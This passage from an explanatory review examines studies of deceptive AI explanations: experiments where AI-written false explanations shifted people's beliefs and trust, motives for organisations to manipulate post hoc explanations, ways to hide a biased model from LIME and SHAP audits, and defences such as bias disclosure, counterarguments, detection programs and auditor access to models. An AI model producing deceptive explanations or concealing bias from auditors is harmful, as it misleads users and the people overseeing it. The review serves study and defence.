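The explanations clearly made the deception more effective, but about 70% of the combined effect in both rows came from people believing the AI's label alone.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison. The researchers suggest that false claims may persuade because they are novel. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often confirmed what people already thought, so people had less reason to change their ratings.

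These explanations were about the headlines, not about how the AI system had reached its verdict. The study therefore shows that deceptive explanations can change beliefs about the world, but it did not test people's mental models of the system. The researchers also selected the better explanations from several that GPT-3 wrote, but this probably doesn't exaggerate what is possible now, because current models write much better.

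*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) used a newer language model and a wider range of subjects, from medicine to mathematics. Its 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong but still came with explanations supporting them. Participants said they had based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Both averages are only slightly above the middle of the scale, but the difference between them is so small that the explanations gave people almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

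People were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they relied on their own knowledge, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. They did this in only about a fifth of cases, presumably when they knew something about the subject. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more than right ones on hard questions.

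Danry and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But the two studies measured different things. This one measured how well informed people thought they were, while the other measured whether people used what they knew to check an answer.

### Who would want to deceive?

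Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. In a cooperative situation, such as a developer debugging a model or a company building a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it, the developer or company gains nothing from a false explanation. The situation is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The bank therefore benefits most from an explanation that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge.

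Schneider and colleagues add several other motives. An insurer could profit from health information that the law forbids it to use. A company might want to stop competitors from copying its model, and an online shop might want its recommendations to sell more. Individual employees can have motives too. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant could refuse the loan, blame the AI and make up an explanation. These are plausible motives rather than documented cases.

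An organisation may be able to mislead people without lying, because post hoc methods can give many different explanations of the same decision, as the LIME kernel width and the eight versions of the Shapley value showed. Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank can pick the explanation that suits it, and nobody outside will notice. A dishonest organisation could also build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations, according to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

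Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations, and that a legal duty to provide them won't make organisations honest. They are right that such a duty achieves little by itself, but "pointless" is too strong. Companies also want their financial accounts to look good, yet these are still useful because auditors check them and false ones carry penalties. A bank's explanation of a decision could likewise give an examiner a specific claim to test.

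### Defences that people have tried

The six law students who had not taken part in the main bail experiment could question the model through interactive software, for instance about how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model, close to the result for students who saw its rules. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and the software answered honestly. A dishonest bank would control the software as well as the explanation. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) adds that people might keep asking for counterfactuals until they get one that fits what they already believe.

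Better evidence supports telling people about a bias directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) deliberately biased a model against women, then asked people to predict with its help whether loan applicants would repay on time. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university and marked down applicants from women's colleges.

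Explanations that showed each feature's influence helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the applicant's university. In both cases, explanations made people more likely to accept the biased predictions, whether or not they had noticed the unfairness. After ten applicants, the researchers told people the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were strongly associated with women. People who saw the university model and were told both facts recognised the unfairness more often and gave women more favourable predictions.

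Some of these people may have realised what the researchers wanted. Even so, disclosing the bias changed their decisions as well as their opinions, whereas the explanations alone had not changed these for the better. Disclosure works as a defence only if someone discovers the bias and is willing to reveal it, which a regulator might do but a bank with something to hide would not.

Another option is to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. The benefit was largest when people thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. In those cases, 35.7% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 51.0% for people who saw no explanation. When people had no idea how to solve the problem, the figures were 45.9% and 54.3%. These figures come from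 small subgroups of a small study. The opposing argument would also have to come from someone independent, since a deceiver who wrote both sides could make the objection weak.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot bad logic, because deceptive explanations in their experiment raised belief in false headlines less when the reasons did not support the conclusion. Bad logic made no significant difference when the explanation attacked a true headline. Nobody in the experiment received any training, and people who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected than anyone else. Checking the logic also doesn't help when an argument is valid but starts from a false claim.

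### Letting auditors run the model

Software can catch some deception that people miss. Schneider and colleagues trained programs on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations. The programs were more than 90% accurate when the deception was major, but rarely more than 60% accurate when it was slight, where guessing gives 50%. An outsider would seldom have labelled examples, so the researchers also tried a method that needs none. It trains 35 stand-in models on the suspect model's inputs and outputs, then checks whether that model's explanations are unusual compared with theirs. This method reliably caught even small omissions but missed other slight distortions.

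More recent work focuses on LIME and SHAP. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) found in *SHLIME* that some combinations of the two methods reveal a hidden bias much better than either does alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports an automatic check that scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones in every test. In these experiments, the researchers already knew how the bias had been hidden, but a real deceiver could study the published checks and adapt.

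Some deception cannot be detected from decisions and explanations alone. Schneider and colleagues point out that if a system always calls cats dogs and explains each answer accordingly, someone who has never seen either animal could not tell that it was wrong. But they also prove that if two cases differ in only one feature and the model decides them differently, that feature must matter, whatever the explanation leaves out. Such pairs may not exist in a bank's records, but anyone who can run the model can create them. Schneider and colleagues therefore want the law to give auditors access to the models themselves. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* supports this with a 2022 proof that an organisation can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations.

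An auditor with access to the model could submit the same loan application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and compare the scores. This would expose a model that uses gender directly, but not one that gives lower scores to applicants from women's colleges. To detect that, the auditor would also have to compare how often the bank approves men and women with similar repayment records.
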